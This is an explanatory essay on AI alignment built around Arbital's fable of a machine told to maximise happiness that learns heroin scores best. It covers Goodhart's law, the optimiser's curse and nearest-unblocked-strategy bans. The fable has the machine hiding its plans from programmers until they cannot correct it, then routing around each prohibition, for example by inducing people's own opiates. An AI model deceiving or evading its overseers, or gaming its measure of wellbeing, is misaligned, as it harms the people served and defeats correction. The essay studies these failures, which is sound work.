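# How an AI told to maximise human happiness could choose drugs: better models of people and crude measures of wellbeing

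## A machine told to make people happy, and the drug it reads about

AI alignment is the study of how to get artificial intelligence systems to do what their designers intend. One of its older worries concerns instructions that sound kind, such as making people happy. Suppose programmers give a machine this goal and a crude measure of people's happiness. While the machine has little information about people, it raises the score by being useful. Later it learns more about them and finds that a drug such as heroin would raise the score much further. Researchers have argued since at least 2003 about whether this last step in the argument is sound.

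The plainest account of this step is *Context disaster*, an article on Arbital, a website of explanatory essays, many of them on alignment. The article responds to a common proposal for keeping AI safe, which is to watch the system while it is still weak, check that it behaves well, and only then let it become more capable. But a weak system and a strong one are like two different barrels. Drawing balls from one barrel supports statistical predictions about the next ball from that barrel, but guarantees nothing about the other. A "context disaster" happens when good behaviour in the weak system fails to carry over to the strong one. The article illustrates how this might happen with a short fable, which it describes as extremely oversimplified, and adds that real failures of the same kind would probably be more complicated.

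### The story, stage by stage

The programmers in the fable want a machine that makes people happy, and they begin by training it to produce smiles. Happiness is their goal, and smiles are the measure (also called a proxy), the quantity that stands in for the goal and that training pushes the machine to increase. A common way to train a machine towards a measure is reinforcement learning, in which behaviour that earns a higher score becomes more likely. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison whose own proposal started much of this debate, wrote in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that reinforcement learning separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. The machine's motive comes from the measure and its means come from its knowledge and abilities, so it can become more capable while its motive stays the same.

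At first, the machine can make people smile only by doing its assigned tasks well. The measure and the intended goal therefore rise together, and the machine looks helpful to anyone watching.

Then the machine becomes somewhat more capable and gains control of some simple robots. In what the article calls "an unfortunate incident", it learns that tickling people also produces smiles. The programmers alter it so that it no longer tickles people to make them smile. Because they have blocked only one action and haven't replaced the measure with the thing they cared about, a later ban on heroin might only lead the machine to the next drug.

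The machine then gets better at modelling people. It reads a copy of Wikipedia and works out that giving people heroin would make them extremely "happy", as its programming defines the word. None of its earlier actions would make people nearly as "happy".

In the remaining stages, the machine predicts that its programmers would object, so it behaves reassuringly until they can no longer correct it. It then turns every galaxy within reach into tiny computers that meet its definition of happiness but feel nothing.

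The heroin step is much easier to accept than those last stages, which require long-range deception and engineering on a scale that nobody knows how to do. People already make and inject heroin. Before it opened the encyclopedia, the machine mainly lacked a piece of information. So a reader who finds the galaxies absurd still has to decide what to think about the drug.

### What the step needs

Three things have to be in place before reading an encyclopedia could lead a machine to heroin.

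The fable depends partly on a measure that stays fixed while the machine learns. Writers on the subject usually express this measure as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number so that a machine can choose the action with the highest expected number. By the time the machine in the fable reads about heroin, its function has already been repaired once, and Arbital never says what it now counts. It might count smiles of an approved sort, or some sign of pleasure. For the fable to work, the function only has to give a drugged person a very high score and stay the same when the machine reads about addiction.

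The machine also has to search, which means comparing the actions open to it and taking the one it predicts will produce the most happiness. A machine that only repeated helpful things it had done before could read the same encyclopedia article and carry on as usual. A machine's option set is all the actions it can think of and carry out at a given time. In the fable, this set grows twice, once when the machine gets the robots and once when it reads the article.

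The last requirement is a world model, an internal picture of how things work that the machine uses to predict the effects of its actions. The quality of this model limits which plans the machine can consider. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, compares a self-driving car with an imagined AI that talks daily with everyone on Earth. The car's model includes streets, signs, cyclists and speed limits, but nothing about the office its passenger walks into, and it cannot represent a plan to manipulate that passenger. The imagined AI has a detailed model of who influences whom across a whole society, so it can plan to manipulate people. Likewise, a machine that models people only as things that smile when their work gets done cannot consider giving them heroin, however strongly its measure of happiness would favour it.

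Suppose that sorting out a person's tax return scores 3 on the machine's measure and improves the person's life by 3, while a supply of heroin scores 500 and makes the person's life worse by 200. If the machine has information about tax returns but not heroin, it does tax returns. Once it has information about both, it picks heroin, even though its measure and its rule for choosing haven't changed.

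The article puts this in more general terms. Let U be the machine's utility function and V the true values of the people it serves, with V set to zero for the case in which nobody runs the machine at all. Let Π₁ be the narrow set of policies (courses of action) available early on, and Π₂ the wider set available later. The disaster is then a pair of conditions:

- the expected V of the policy in Π₁ that scores best on U is above zero;
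- the expected V of the policy in Π₂ that scores best on U is below zero.

Running the machine does people good in the first period, but in the second they would have been better off without it. The same U appears in both lines. As the article says of its fable, "The same decision system produced a new problem in the new context."

The machine can therefore choose the drug without making any factual mistake. It may correctly predict the addiction, the ruined health and the horror of its programmers, but its choice depends on how its measure of happiness scores them. If the measure gives them little weight, learning about them in more detail changes little. The people who wrote the measure made the mistake, because it counts something different from what they meant by happiness.

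Arbital's fable simply stipulates that the machine concludes heroin is best. A critic may fairly ask which measures of happiness would support that conclusion, since the answer depends on how a measure treats time. A measure that adds up moments of intense pleasure over the next hour would strongly favour heroin, but one that adds up smiles over a lifetime might not, because addicts often live badly and die young.

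### Smiles, jars and electrodes

The pattern is much older than the field. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for an online reading group, connects it with genies and King Midas, and says it had been applied to intelligent machines by 1947, in Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands". The robots in the story are under orders to serve people and guard them from harm. In the novel that followed, a woman complains to the robots that she is bored, and they give her a drug called euphoride, which wipes her mind and leaves her content. A drug was therefore among the first examples of the pattern in machines, before the example of smiles.

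The smiles came from a serious proposal that Hibbard (2001) made in *Super-intelligent Machines* for making machines far cleverer than people safe to live with. He rejected fixed laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots, because laws are ambiguous and he disliked the thought of "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted machines with an innate love of humans instead. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then wire the result into more complex machines as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness reinforces whatever the machine has just done and unhappiness discourages it. The machines could also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and treat those predictions as values too.

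Hibbard himself saw part of the danger. In the same column he warned against reducing a machine's values to one number, such as average human happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. His model was a mother who values each of her children. His warning describes the same kind of failure as the heroin problem, in which an action that nobody had in mind improves the number but defeats its purpose.

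Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made Hibbard's proposal his standard example of what can go wrong. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) told Hibbard that many AI researchers had made similar mistakes, but that Hibbard had put his in print. In a 2008 book chapter, Yudkowsky imagined a neural network trained to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones. Such a network might also class a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. A very powerful AI built around it could appear "to work fine during development" and then fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes the chapter at length in order to attack it. Hibbard replied that a machine able to do this could certainly tell a smiley face from a person.

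That disagreement is about recognition. Heroin raises a different problem, because the person taking it is real and the pleasure may be too. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, comes closer to this problem when he grants Hibbard a machine that recognises human smiles perfectly. He argues that even this machine would only seem to work during its "childhood", when it had no way to get smiles except by pleasing its programmers. With enough power, it would fix people's faces into permanent smiles. Better recognition would not prevent this, because every smile the machine counted would be a genuine human facial expression.

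Later writers considered machines that measure happiness in the brain instead of the face, and found similar shortcuts. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* describes a superintelligence that is told to maximise human happiness and rewires people so that they are "happiest when sitting quietly in jars", because one change to human neurology might be easier than building and running a utopia for people as they are. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, draw on the neuroscience of the time, which held that pleasure is a "gloss" that certain small regions of the brain add to a sensation. A machine told to maximise pleasure in this sense could use advanced drugs or neurosurgery to add the gloss to everything a person feels, or alter the brain so that one easily provided experience, such as lying still on the ground, receives all of it. Muehlhauser and Helm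 find a similar problem with telling a machine to satisfy desires instead. People's desires are inconsistent and conflict with those of others, so a machine might do better by rewriting the desires than by fulfilling them.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these arguments to a wide public, gave a similar series of examples. In John Danaher's account for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Bostrom starts with the goal of making people smile, which a machine could meet by paralysing their facial muscles. If the programmers rule out direct interference with the face, the machine can stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles. If they ask for happiness instead of smiles, the machine can put electrodes into people's pleasure centres. Bostrom calls this kind of failure perverse instantiation.

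These are all thought experiments, several of them by people who worked together or read one another closely, and having more of them does not make the outcome more probable. They do show that the problem isn't limited to smiles. Each writer took a measure that seemed closer to what people want and found an unwelcome way to score well on it.

Hibbard came to accept a version of the criticism. By 2008 he had changed his proposal so that machines would value people's "long-term life satisfaction", a far better target than a smile. But in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted that an AI built this way would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. His 2015 book repeats that the original design might lead AI agents to alter people so that they express more happiness. A drawing beside that passage shows a machine earning its reward by helping a man, then operating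 on his brain so that it gets the reward whether it helps him or not. Hibbard's remedy was to judge possible futures by the values people hold now, before the machine can change them. He never agreed with the argument about smiley faces, and wrote in 2012 that admitting the true error had made it moot.

The concession carries some weight because it comes from the person with most reason to resist it. But altering brains until they are easy to please is not quite the same as handing out heroin, whose harms any encyclopedia describes. Hibbard had addressed drugs years earlier. In May 2003 Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list that a measure built from faces, voices and body language "gets satisfied by euphoride", borrowing the name of Williamson's drug. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) replied that this described a crude reflex for immediate reward, whereas an intelligent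 machine would predict the long-term effects of its actions. Its model of the world would connect happiness with family life, food and shelter, exercise, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, poor health and drug addiction. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice was a simple value of his own, and that his model of the world never led him to consider drugging her to hear it.

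Both men expected a capable machine to understand people well. Yudkowsky thought this understanding would lead it to choose the drug, while Hibbard thought it would keep the machine from doing so. If a machine steadily pursues a crude measure of happiness, does understanding people better make it more or less dangerous?

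## The case that better knowledge leads a fixed measure to worse choices

Yudkowsky thinks a better understanding of people makes such a machine more dangerous, even if it is neither malicious nor confused. His argument starts from the fact that if a machine always takes the option with the highest score, adding options can't lower that score. The choice can still get worse in ways the score doesn't measure. A diner who always orders the cheapest dish will never pay more because the menu got longer, but may well eat worse.

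Let a₁ be the action that scores best on the measure U in the narrow option set Π₁, and a₂ the one that scores best in a wider set Π₂ that includes all of Π₁. A context disaster occurs when the expected true value V is positive for a₁ but negative for a₂, or E[V(a₁)] > 0 > E[V(a₂)]. The expected score on U can't fall when the options widen, as long as the machine's new knowledge doesn't change its estimates for the old actions. V can fall but doesn't have to, so Yudkowsky has to show that a fall is likely when U is a crude measure and the machine is good at searching.

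Arbital also distinguishes the machine's predictions from its programmers'. In the early period, both predict that the machine's plan will benefit people. Later, the machine predicts that its new plan will leave people worse off than if nobody had switched it on, but carries it out anyway because it chooses plans according to U. Deception is involved only if the machine foresaw a bad outcome in the early period and its programmers did not. Arbital treats that as a separate problem, the "treacherous turn", and the choice of heroin doesn't depend on it.

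A machine can move from Π₁ to Π₂ just by reading. The robots in the fable could perhaps have handled a syringe all along. But a machine that doesn't know what heroin does would expect injecting people with it to produce about as much happiness as injecting them with salt water, so it would never choose to. The machine would make the same choice whether we call heroin a new option or an old option with a corrected estimate.

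Engineers can keep a machine away from robots, money and pharmacies, but they can't keep it from learning what opioids do if it is to help doctors treat pain or depression.

### Four options, added one at a time

In this example with invented numbers, a machine learns about four options one at a time and always picks the one it knows of that scores highest on its measure. Doing chores for people scores 3 and is worth 3 to them. Tickling them scores 4 and is worth nothing. Treating depression scores 20 and is worth 20. Heroin scores 50 and does 40 points of harm. Each option scores higher than the last, so the machine switches every time it learns of a new one.

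| What the machine knows about | What it picks | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chores | Chores | 3 | 3 |
| Chores, tickling | Tickling | 4 | 0 |
| Chores, tickling, treating depression | Treating depression | 20 | 20 |
| All of these and heroin | Heroin | 50 | −40 |

U rises at every step, while V goes from 3 to 0 to 20 to −40. Programmers who watched the machine only up to the third row would have good reason to be pleased. V fell when the machine turned to tickling, but the machine then learned medicine and did more good than ever, so a trend line through the first three values of V would point up.

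The machine found both the treatment for depression and heroin through the same process of learning more. If it went on to discover a therapy with U = 60 and V = 60, it would drop heroin at once. Or suppose the measure looked further ahead and gave heroin a U of only 15, because of the misery that addiction brings later. The machine would then carry on treating depression, however much it learned about heroin. That is roughly what Hibbard expected when he said that an intelligent machine would predict the long-term effects of its actions. The machine's choice therefore depends on which option scores highest on the measure, and depends little on how many good options it knows about or how good they are.

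The table can't show that heroin would come top in real life, because its author put it there. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) sets out conditions a model must meet to inform a much bigger claim, that almost any goal leads to human extinction if a machine pursues it to the extreme. One condition is that the model must not contain things like "happy" or "harm" as basic ingredients, so a model in which the machine has one action labelled "help" and another labelled "harm" is uninformative. The table fails this condition because it assigns each option a value from the start. It shows that the argument is consistent, but Yudkowsky still needs some reason to expect bad options to rank highest.

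### Why a bad option might score highest

Part of his case is about designers. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes a programmer who considers the options that come to mind, finds that the one with the highest U is also good for people, and concludes that a machine maximising U would be good. The machine then searches a larger set, which contains an option the programmer never considered, the unforeseen maximum, with a higher U and a much lower V. The mathematics is the same as for the narrow and wide option sets, except that the narrow set is now the options the programmer thought of instead of the options available to the machine early on. A machine could therefore choose an unforeseen maximum on its first day, with no early period of good behaviour.

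Arbital's example comes from a talk that the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber gave at the 2009 Singularity Summit. Schmidhuber proposed that the best goal for an AI was to keep getting better at compressing what it perceives, by finding patterns that allow a shorter description. He thought this would lead the AI to do science and make art. Yudkowsky suggested from the audience that it would do something else, such as building a device that encrypts long, regular streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. The stream looks random until the key arrives and then compresses to almost nothing, so each new key yields an enormous gain in compression. This would score higher than physics or painting on Schmidhuber's measure, but hardly anyone would value it.

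According to Arbital, a distinguished researcher can miss this because people who look for ways to satisfy a criterion also look, without noticing, for things that they would like and that seem normal. Someone trying to think of ways to make a grandmother smile will come up with visits and flowers without considering heroin. Arbital adds that some people find the objection hard to accept even after hearing it, because they are attached to a goal that really is noble.

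These are claims about psychology, and Arbital supports them with a handful of cases in which researchers seemed to make the mistake. The claims also fit heroin rather badly, because everyone has heard of it and Yudkowsky raised a happiness drug as an objection in 2003. Designers who looked for problems would find this one within minutes. In the fable, heroin represents options that nobody has thought of. It is a good illustration because readers recognise it, but for the same reason a real programmer would be less likely to overlook it.

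The other part of the case is about measures. GreaterWrong's *Edge instantiation*, a wiki page that Yudkowsky last edited in 2016, describes a tendency for the best-scoring option to be extreme and unnatural. Its example is again the machine that makes smiles. A random pick from all the things that count as smiling faces would often be an ordinary face. But a machine that maximises the number of faces it makes from a given amount of matter will make each one as small as it can. Size goes to whichever extreme allows the most faces because the goal doesn't specify it, not because of a vague definition and bad luck. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has made the same observation about optimisation in general. A machine that pursued as much human safety as possible would drive human freedom to zero, unless freedom also counted.

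Heroin fits this pattern better than it fits the story of the forgetful designer. A measure of felt pleasure leaves a person's health, independence and length of life free to vary. It also doesn't require the pleasure to have anything to do with events in their life. The pleasure of a good day comes through friends, meals and work, which take effort to arrange and produce only so much of it. A drug acts on the brain without any of them. If intensity of pleasure is what counts, it isn't surprising that the highest scores come from whatever produces the feeling most directly.

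The GreaterWrong page names two assumptions behind this. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent machine can have almost any goal, so intelligence alone won't lead it to the intended one. The second is that human values are complicated. If they were simple enough to write down in full, the most extreme option would also be the best one. Arbital compares hoping to capture human values in a simple formula to hoping to find a 1,000-byte program that prints something close to *Hamlet*. A reader who believes that only pleasure makes a life go well will not accept the comparison, at least for wellbeing.

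### Goodhart's law and the optimiser's curse

Economists have a related and much older worry. Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. His law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives the example of IBM, which once paid programmers by the line of code. Lines of code were somewhat related to useful work until programmers could earn more by writing longer programs.

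The optimiser's curse is that whoever picks the option with the highest estimated value will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high, even if the estimates are right on average. It happens without anyone gaming a rule on purpose, which is what Goodhart's law usually brings to mind. In Arbital's illustration, five of ten actions are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value are typically off by about $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates are typically off by $100. If the errors follow a bell curve, one of the bad actions will have the highest estimate about nine times in ten, and the highest estimate among the bad five will average nearly $100. The chooser has no bias towards bad actions but usually picks one of them, because the least accurate estimates are the most likely to be far too high.

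Yudkowsky's term "Goodhart's Curse" combines the two ideas. A machine that searches for high values of U will tend to find options where U is higher than V, just as a bidder who overestimates the prize tends to win an auction. According to Arbital, the problem is likely to grow as the machine becomes more powerful, because a search through more options has more chances to run into a large error. The machine needs no malice to exploit these errors. It selects for high U and ignores V, so it tends to favour options whose U is too high.

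Arbital gives a second heroin example, in which better knowledge causes harm in a different way. Programmers tell a machine that human values are whatever a certain formula extracts from human brains. The formula is wrong from the start, but the machine is safe at first because it knows little about brains and is unsure what the formula will yield. It treats people's behaviour as evidence, so it takes notice when someone shouts "stop!" Later it scans a brain in full detail and finds that the formula, as written, recommends giving people heroin, "because that is what human brains maximally want". Shouting now has no effect, because the machine learns nothing new about the formula from it.

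The example is a warning against relying on a machine's uncertainty about human values to keep it careful. Good evidence removes uncertainty, and if the machine is uncertain about the wrong question, more evidence will only make it confident of a wrong answer.

### Does a measure that overstates lead to harm?

So far the argument shows only that if a machine chooses by U, the option it picks will turn out to be worse than its score. This is a much weaker result than V < 0, and a small calculation shows how large the gap is.

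Suppose that the true value V varies across options along a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The measure U equals V plus an independent error with the same distribution. A machine that picks the best of 10 options by U gets, on average, U = 2.18 and V = 1.09. If it searches 1,000 options instead, it gets U = 4.58 and V = 2.29. Because V and the error vary equally, on average half of any high score is error. The wider search more than doubles the overstatement, as the optimiser's curse predicts, but it also more than doubles the true value. In this model people should want the machine to search as widely as possible.

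*The reverse Goodhart problem*, an essay on GreaterWrong, distinguishes two claims about maximising a proxy. The first is that it almost certainly does less for the true goal than maximising the goal itself would, which is close to a tautology. In the calculation above, a machine that could measure V directly would have reached 1.54 with 10 options and 3.24 with 1,000. The second is that the true goal eventually starts to fall as the machine pushes the proxy harder, which need not happen. Many informal statements of Goodhart's law fail to separate the two claims.

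Arbital acknowledges that nobody had convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse, and credits the mathematician Scott Garrabrant with a counterexample based on normal distributions much like the one above. Several papers have since proposed conditions.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out the normal case in general. Let a be the variance of V, b the variance of the error, and c the covariance between them, which is positive if they tend to rise together. Among options that score above some high bar m on the measure, the average true value is then about

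m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = b = 1 and c = 0 the fraction is one half, as in the calculation above. Majka and El-Mhamdi state the result for a goal that varies more than the error. But a + c is the covariance between V and U, so when the distributions are bell curves, the formula gives a rising V for any measure that was positively correlated with the goal to begin with. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign. Among the highest scorers the measure stops helping much to tell better options from worse ones, yet V keeps rising. If all errors were like this, people would be better off if the machine in the fable read the whole of Wikipedia.

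### What it takes for true value to fall

The bell curve is a favourable assumption, because it makes very large errors extremely rare. Some quantities have heavy tails, meaning that enormous values turn up far more often than they would under a bell curve. Height has a light tail and wealth has a heavy one. If two strangers' heights add up to 14 feet, both are probably tall, but if their wealth adds up to a billion dollars, one of them probably owns nearly all of it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the error determines whether pushing a measure too far merely fails to help the goal or actively harms it.

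*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines the case where the error in the measure has a much heavier tail than the true value, V, and is independent of it. As the bar on the measured score, U, rises, the average V of the options that clear it approaches the average for all options, because their high scores come from the error. If the error is sufficiently light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the average V rises without limit instead.

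If the error is independent of V, choosing by U is never worse on average than choosing at random, however heavy the error's tail, because an option with a higher V always has at least as good a chance of exceeding any given threshold on U. This is little comfort when a random choice would probably do harm, as most of the things a machine could inject into a person would.

A search will pick out worse-than-average options only if the error and the value are connected. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the largest errors occur mostly where V is small, and V falls to its lowest possible level as the bar on U rises. In one version, doubling an already high bar cuts the average V to about a quarter. The fall is faster when the error has a lighter tail, the opposite of what one would expect if heavy tails were the whole problem.

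A connection between error and value can also make optimisation fail, even without a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues describe a measure that is exact for very good and very bad options but noisy for middling ones, with errors that average out to zero. The highest scores then go mainly to middling options that happened to be overrated, and V stops rising. They also examined two reward models, which are programs trained on people's ratings to score a chatbot's answers. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and the team suspected that a connection between error and value had caused the fall in quality that other researchers saw under heavy optimisation.

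### Goods that the measure leaves out

Besides containing statistical error, a measure can leave out something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which people care about several goods, the measure includes only some of them, and all the goods draw on limited resources. If the machine's changes to the world settle at a final state, every omitted good ends up at its minimum, because any resources still used for it could have gone towards a good the measure includes.

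Their example is a website that recommends content. It has four goods: advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of content, and the wellbeing of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The measure includes only revenue and engagement. As an illustration, suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and wellbeing at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the machine shifts resources evenly from the omitted pair to the measured pair, the total rises until all four stand at 5, which makes 20. If the machine continues until the omitted goods reach zero, the measured ones reach about 7.1 each and the total falls to 14.1, although the measure has risen throughout. Until the four goods are equal, the machine is correcting a real imbalance, and an observer would have good reason to approve.

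Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can become arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted good must be able to fall far enough. When both conditions hold, maximising any measure that leaves out even one good will eventually do severe damage, whichever search method the machine uses.

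Putting everything people value into the measure may not be enough, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They report a recent criticism by Neth that the earlier model considers only measures with something missing, and they study measures that reward every good but weigh them differently from people. For example, an AI running a restaurant might be rewarded for both the number of meals it serves and the satisfaction of its customers. For some ways of weighing the two, the highest-scoring plan is to serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction entirely.

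Suppose that in the invented heroin example, the drug's V of −40 consists of 50 points of pleasure and a loss of 90 points in health, freedom and relationships. Treating depression is worth 20 points, all from feeling better. If the measure counts the losses at a fraction w of their proper weight, heroin scores 50 − 90w, which is higher than the treatment's score whenever w is less than one third. A machine whose measure gives the losses a quarter of their proper weight would therefore still choose heroin.

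### One wrong answer at the top

Cross and colleagues also ask how accurate a measure must be to rule out a catastrophe. They begin with a finite number of possible states of the world, each with a value between 0 and 1. If people rate no state as perfect, a measure that is wrong about just one state can lead a powerful machine to the worst possible outcome.

Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a railway junction where an AI controls two switches, which gives four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last is a collision. The AI's measure matches the first three values but gives the collision 1.0, so the AI chooses the collision even though its measure is right about three of the four settings. Twenty switches would give about a million settings, and an AI whose measure was right about all but one could still choose the collision. The result is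 slightly better if people regard several states as perfect, because the measure then has to be wrong about all of those as well for the AI to choose a disaster. But when the possible states form a continuous range, the researchers prove that no standard of agreement short of perfection rules out a disastrous measure, because someone can always take the true values and add a very thin spike of false value at the worst point.

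The proof shows that such measures exist, but Cross and colleagues note that it doesn't show how likely training is to produce one. They describe their own spike as not particularly natural. For most purposes this is a serious limitation, because a measure that is right about everything except a train crash, which it rates very highly, sounds like something designed to fail.

A different mistake seems much easier to make by accident. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a measure that rewards an intermediate step as well as the goal itself. Reaching the goal earns a large reward, M, but the machine must then spend a long time in an ordinary state. If it stays at the intermediate step instead, it can repeatedly collect a twentieth of M on average. This adds up to more, so the best policy under that measure is never to reach the goal. Many people value feeling good partly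 because it accompanies or encourages other things, such as friendship and achievement. If a measure rewards each hour of the feeling, a machine may score highest by supplying the feeling without ever providing the others.

### Which of these conditions heroin meets

Heavy tails don't seem to explain the heroin case. A human brain can presumably feel only so much pleasure, so a drug can't produce the runaway scores that those theorems rely on. Heavy tails are a more plausible explanation for the galaxies full of tiny smiling faces, because the brain's capacity for pleasure doesn't limit the number of faces.

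Heroin meets the condition about missing goods, at least if the measure is as crude as the one in the fable. A measure of pleasure leaves out health, freedom and relationships, which addiction uses up. The theorem concerns a machine that keeps pushing a whole world towards its limits, whereas the fable requires only one bad choice for one person.

The error and the harm are also connected, which is probably the strongest point in favour of Yudkowsky's example. In ordinary life, pleasure goes with things that are good for people because those things tend to cause it. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a correlation among observed outcomes is not the same as knowledge of what will follow from a policy. A drug produces pleasure without the usual causes, and addiction then erodes those causes. A measure of pleasure therefore overrates heroin for much the same reason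 that heroin is bad for people, without anyone having to insert an error into the measure deliberately.

Heroin is less certain to come top, because a measure that covers a whole lifetime would count addiction against it. But some of the misery of addiction comes from running out of the drug or having to pay for it, and a machine with a steady supply could prevent that.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that the general outlook is worse than this uncertainty suggests. Nobody can write V down in full, so nobody can check how the error behaves or find in advance the point where further optimisation turns harmful. A measure of something as complicated as human preferences also leaves many things free to go wrong. The paper concludes that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Being unable to find the turning point in advance is a good reason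 for caution, but not knowing which case applies isn't evidence for the worst one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is more moderate, arguing that the known mechanisms don't imply that every proxy turns harmful and that the result depends on the measure, the available choices and the setting.

In the table of four options, the programmers can easily fix this by removing heroin. The machine then goes back to treating depression, and V returns to 20. This works only as long as the machine doesn't know of a fifth option that resembles heroin.

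## Why forbidding each bad action may not be enough

Suppose the programmers rule out heroin by subtracting 100 points from any plan in which the machine gives it to someone, so that such a plan scores −50 instead of 50. Suppose the machine then learns about cocaine, which scores 45 and does 35 points of harm. The penalty doesn't apply to cocaine, so the machine switches to it, and people end up almost as badly off as they were before the ban. A bigger penalty on heroin wouldn't help, because it wouldn't change cocaine's score.

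Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* is named after the action that most resembles a forbidden one but falls outside the prohibition. The machine chose the forbidden action because it scored highest on the measure, and similar actions probably score highly for the same reason. If the programmers block that action, the machine's next choice is therefore likely to resemble it.

### From heroin to the brain's own opiates

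In Arbital's longer version of this story, the programmers have the advantage that they notice each of the machine's plans before it acts, and that it lets them edit its utility function. The machine's goal is human happiness, defined in terms of brain states. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. When it starts planning to give people heroin, the programmers add their penalty.

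That penalty covers one drug, so the machine's next plan uses cocaine. The programmers then penalise everything on the current list of prohibited drugs. But the list can't include a drug that nobody has made yet, so the machine starts thinking about how to develop one. After some work, the programmers find a rule broad enough to stop this, which forbids the machine from forcibly giving anyone any psychoactive drug.

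This penalty covers every drug, but only if the machine administers it, so the machine plans to build a separate system to administer heroin. When the programmers extend the penalty to machines in general, it plans to pay people to do the job. The programmers then extend the penalty to anyone who gives people happiness-producing drugs without their consent. They have to word this version carefully, because if it is slightly too broad, the machine will try to close down the better parts of psychiatric hospitals.

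The machine can still seek people's consent, so it plans an advertising campaign to persuade them to take heroin. The programmers penalise persuasion by machines too, and the machine goes back to helping landladies. This fix seems to work until the machine becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will. It then notices that it could alter people's brains to produce extremely high levels of their own opiates, and look after their twitching bodies. Nobody would be administering a drug or persuading anyone to take one, so none of the penalties would apply.

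The bans dealt with which drug people received, who gave it to them and whether they agreed. The machine could change all of these without lowering its score much, because the score depends only on the resulting state of the brain.

Arbital grants that the story might end less badly if the machine kept checking new kinds of plans with its users and letting them change its goals. The programmers would then have to make endless corrections, but there would be no disaster. Arbital advises against relying on this.

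### When a ban is enough

Some bans do work. According to Arbital, the problem is likely to recur when three conditions all hold. First, the machine chooses actions for their consequences, or searches in some similar way, so whatever led it to the blocked action can also lead it to similar ones. Second, there are too many similar actions for anyone to list. Third, the programmers lack a complete definition of what they value. If they had one, they could give it to the machine and wouldn't need bans.

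In noughts and crosses, programmers can list every option, so if they penalise a program for playing in the centre, they can check that none of the other eight squares serves the same strategic purpose. They can't make the same check after penalising an AI for giving people heroin, because nobody knows how many other molecules, devices or social arrangements would have much the same effect.

Chess has far too many positions to list, but its rules define exactly what counts as winning, so programmers don't need an endless series of patches to specify which positions are good. Arbital also imagines a very early chess program that plays badly and, for some strange reason, keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board. If the programmers forbid that move, the program may well move its queen to the left edge instead, for the same reason.

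Arbital argues that adding an instruction such as "make people happy, but not in a weird and worthless way" may not solve the problem, because a short word can stand for a very complicated boundary. "Poisonous" is one word, but describing the exact set of molecules it covers would be an enormous task. If human values are as complicated as Yudkowsky believes, what "worthless" covers is even harder to describe, and a set of examples labelled "not this kind" would leave much of the boundary undefined.

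### Drugs designed to avoid the law

People often respond to laws in the same way. When a law forbids a profitable practice, businesses may switch to a similar one that is technically legal. Arbital concedes that people obeying laws are a poor analogy for algorithms, but one well-documented case involves drugs.

*Legislating novel psychoactive substances* (Rock, Treble and Copeland, 2026) uses 15 years of toxicology reports on deaths in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to study drugs that chemists design to imitate banned ones while avoiding the laws against them. British law had long prohibited named drugs and some chemical families, and from 2009 the government added new ones as they appeared. In 2011 it introduced emergency bans, which it could impose before gathering full evidence of harm. A 2016 Act then prohibited the supply of every other psychoactive substance unless the law exempted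 it. The Act is closer to a list of permitted drugs than a list of forbidden ones, and Arbital recommends a similar change for AI.

The 2016 Act ended open sales in shops, but deaths involving synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis, continued. Much of the supply came from China, which banned one of these compounds, 5F-ADB, in 2018. Toxicologists detected it 50 times that year and 5 times the next. Over the same period, combined detections of three related compounds that China didn't ban until 2021 rose from 4 to 49.

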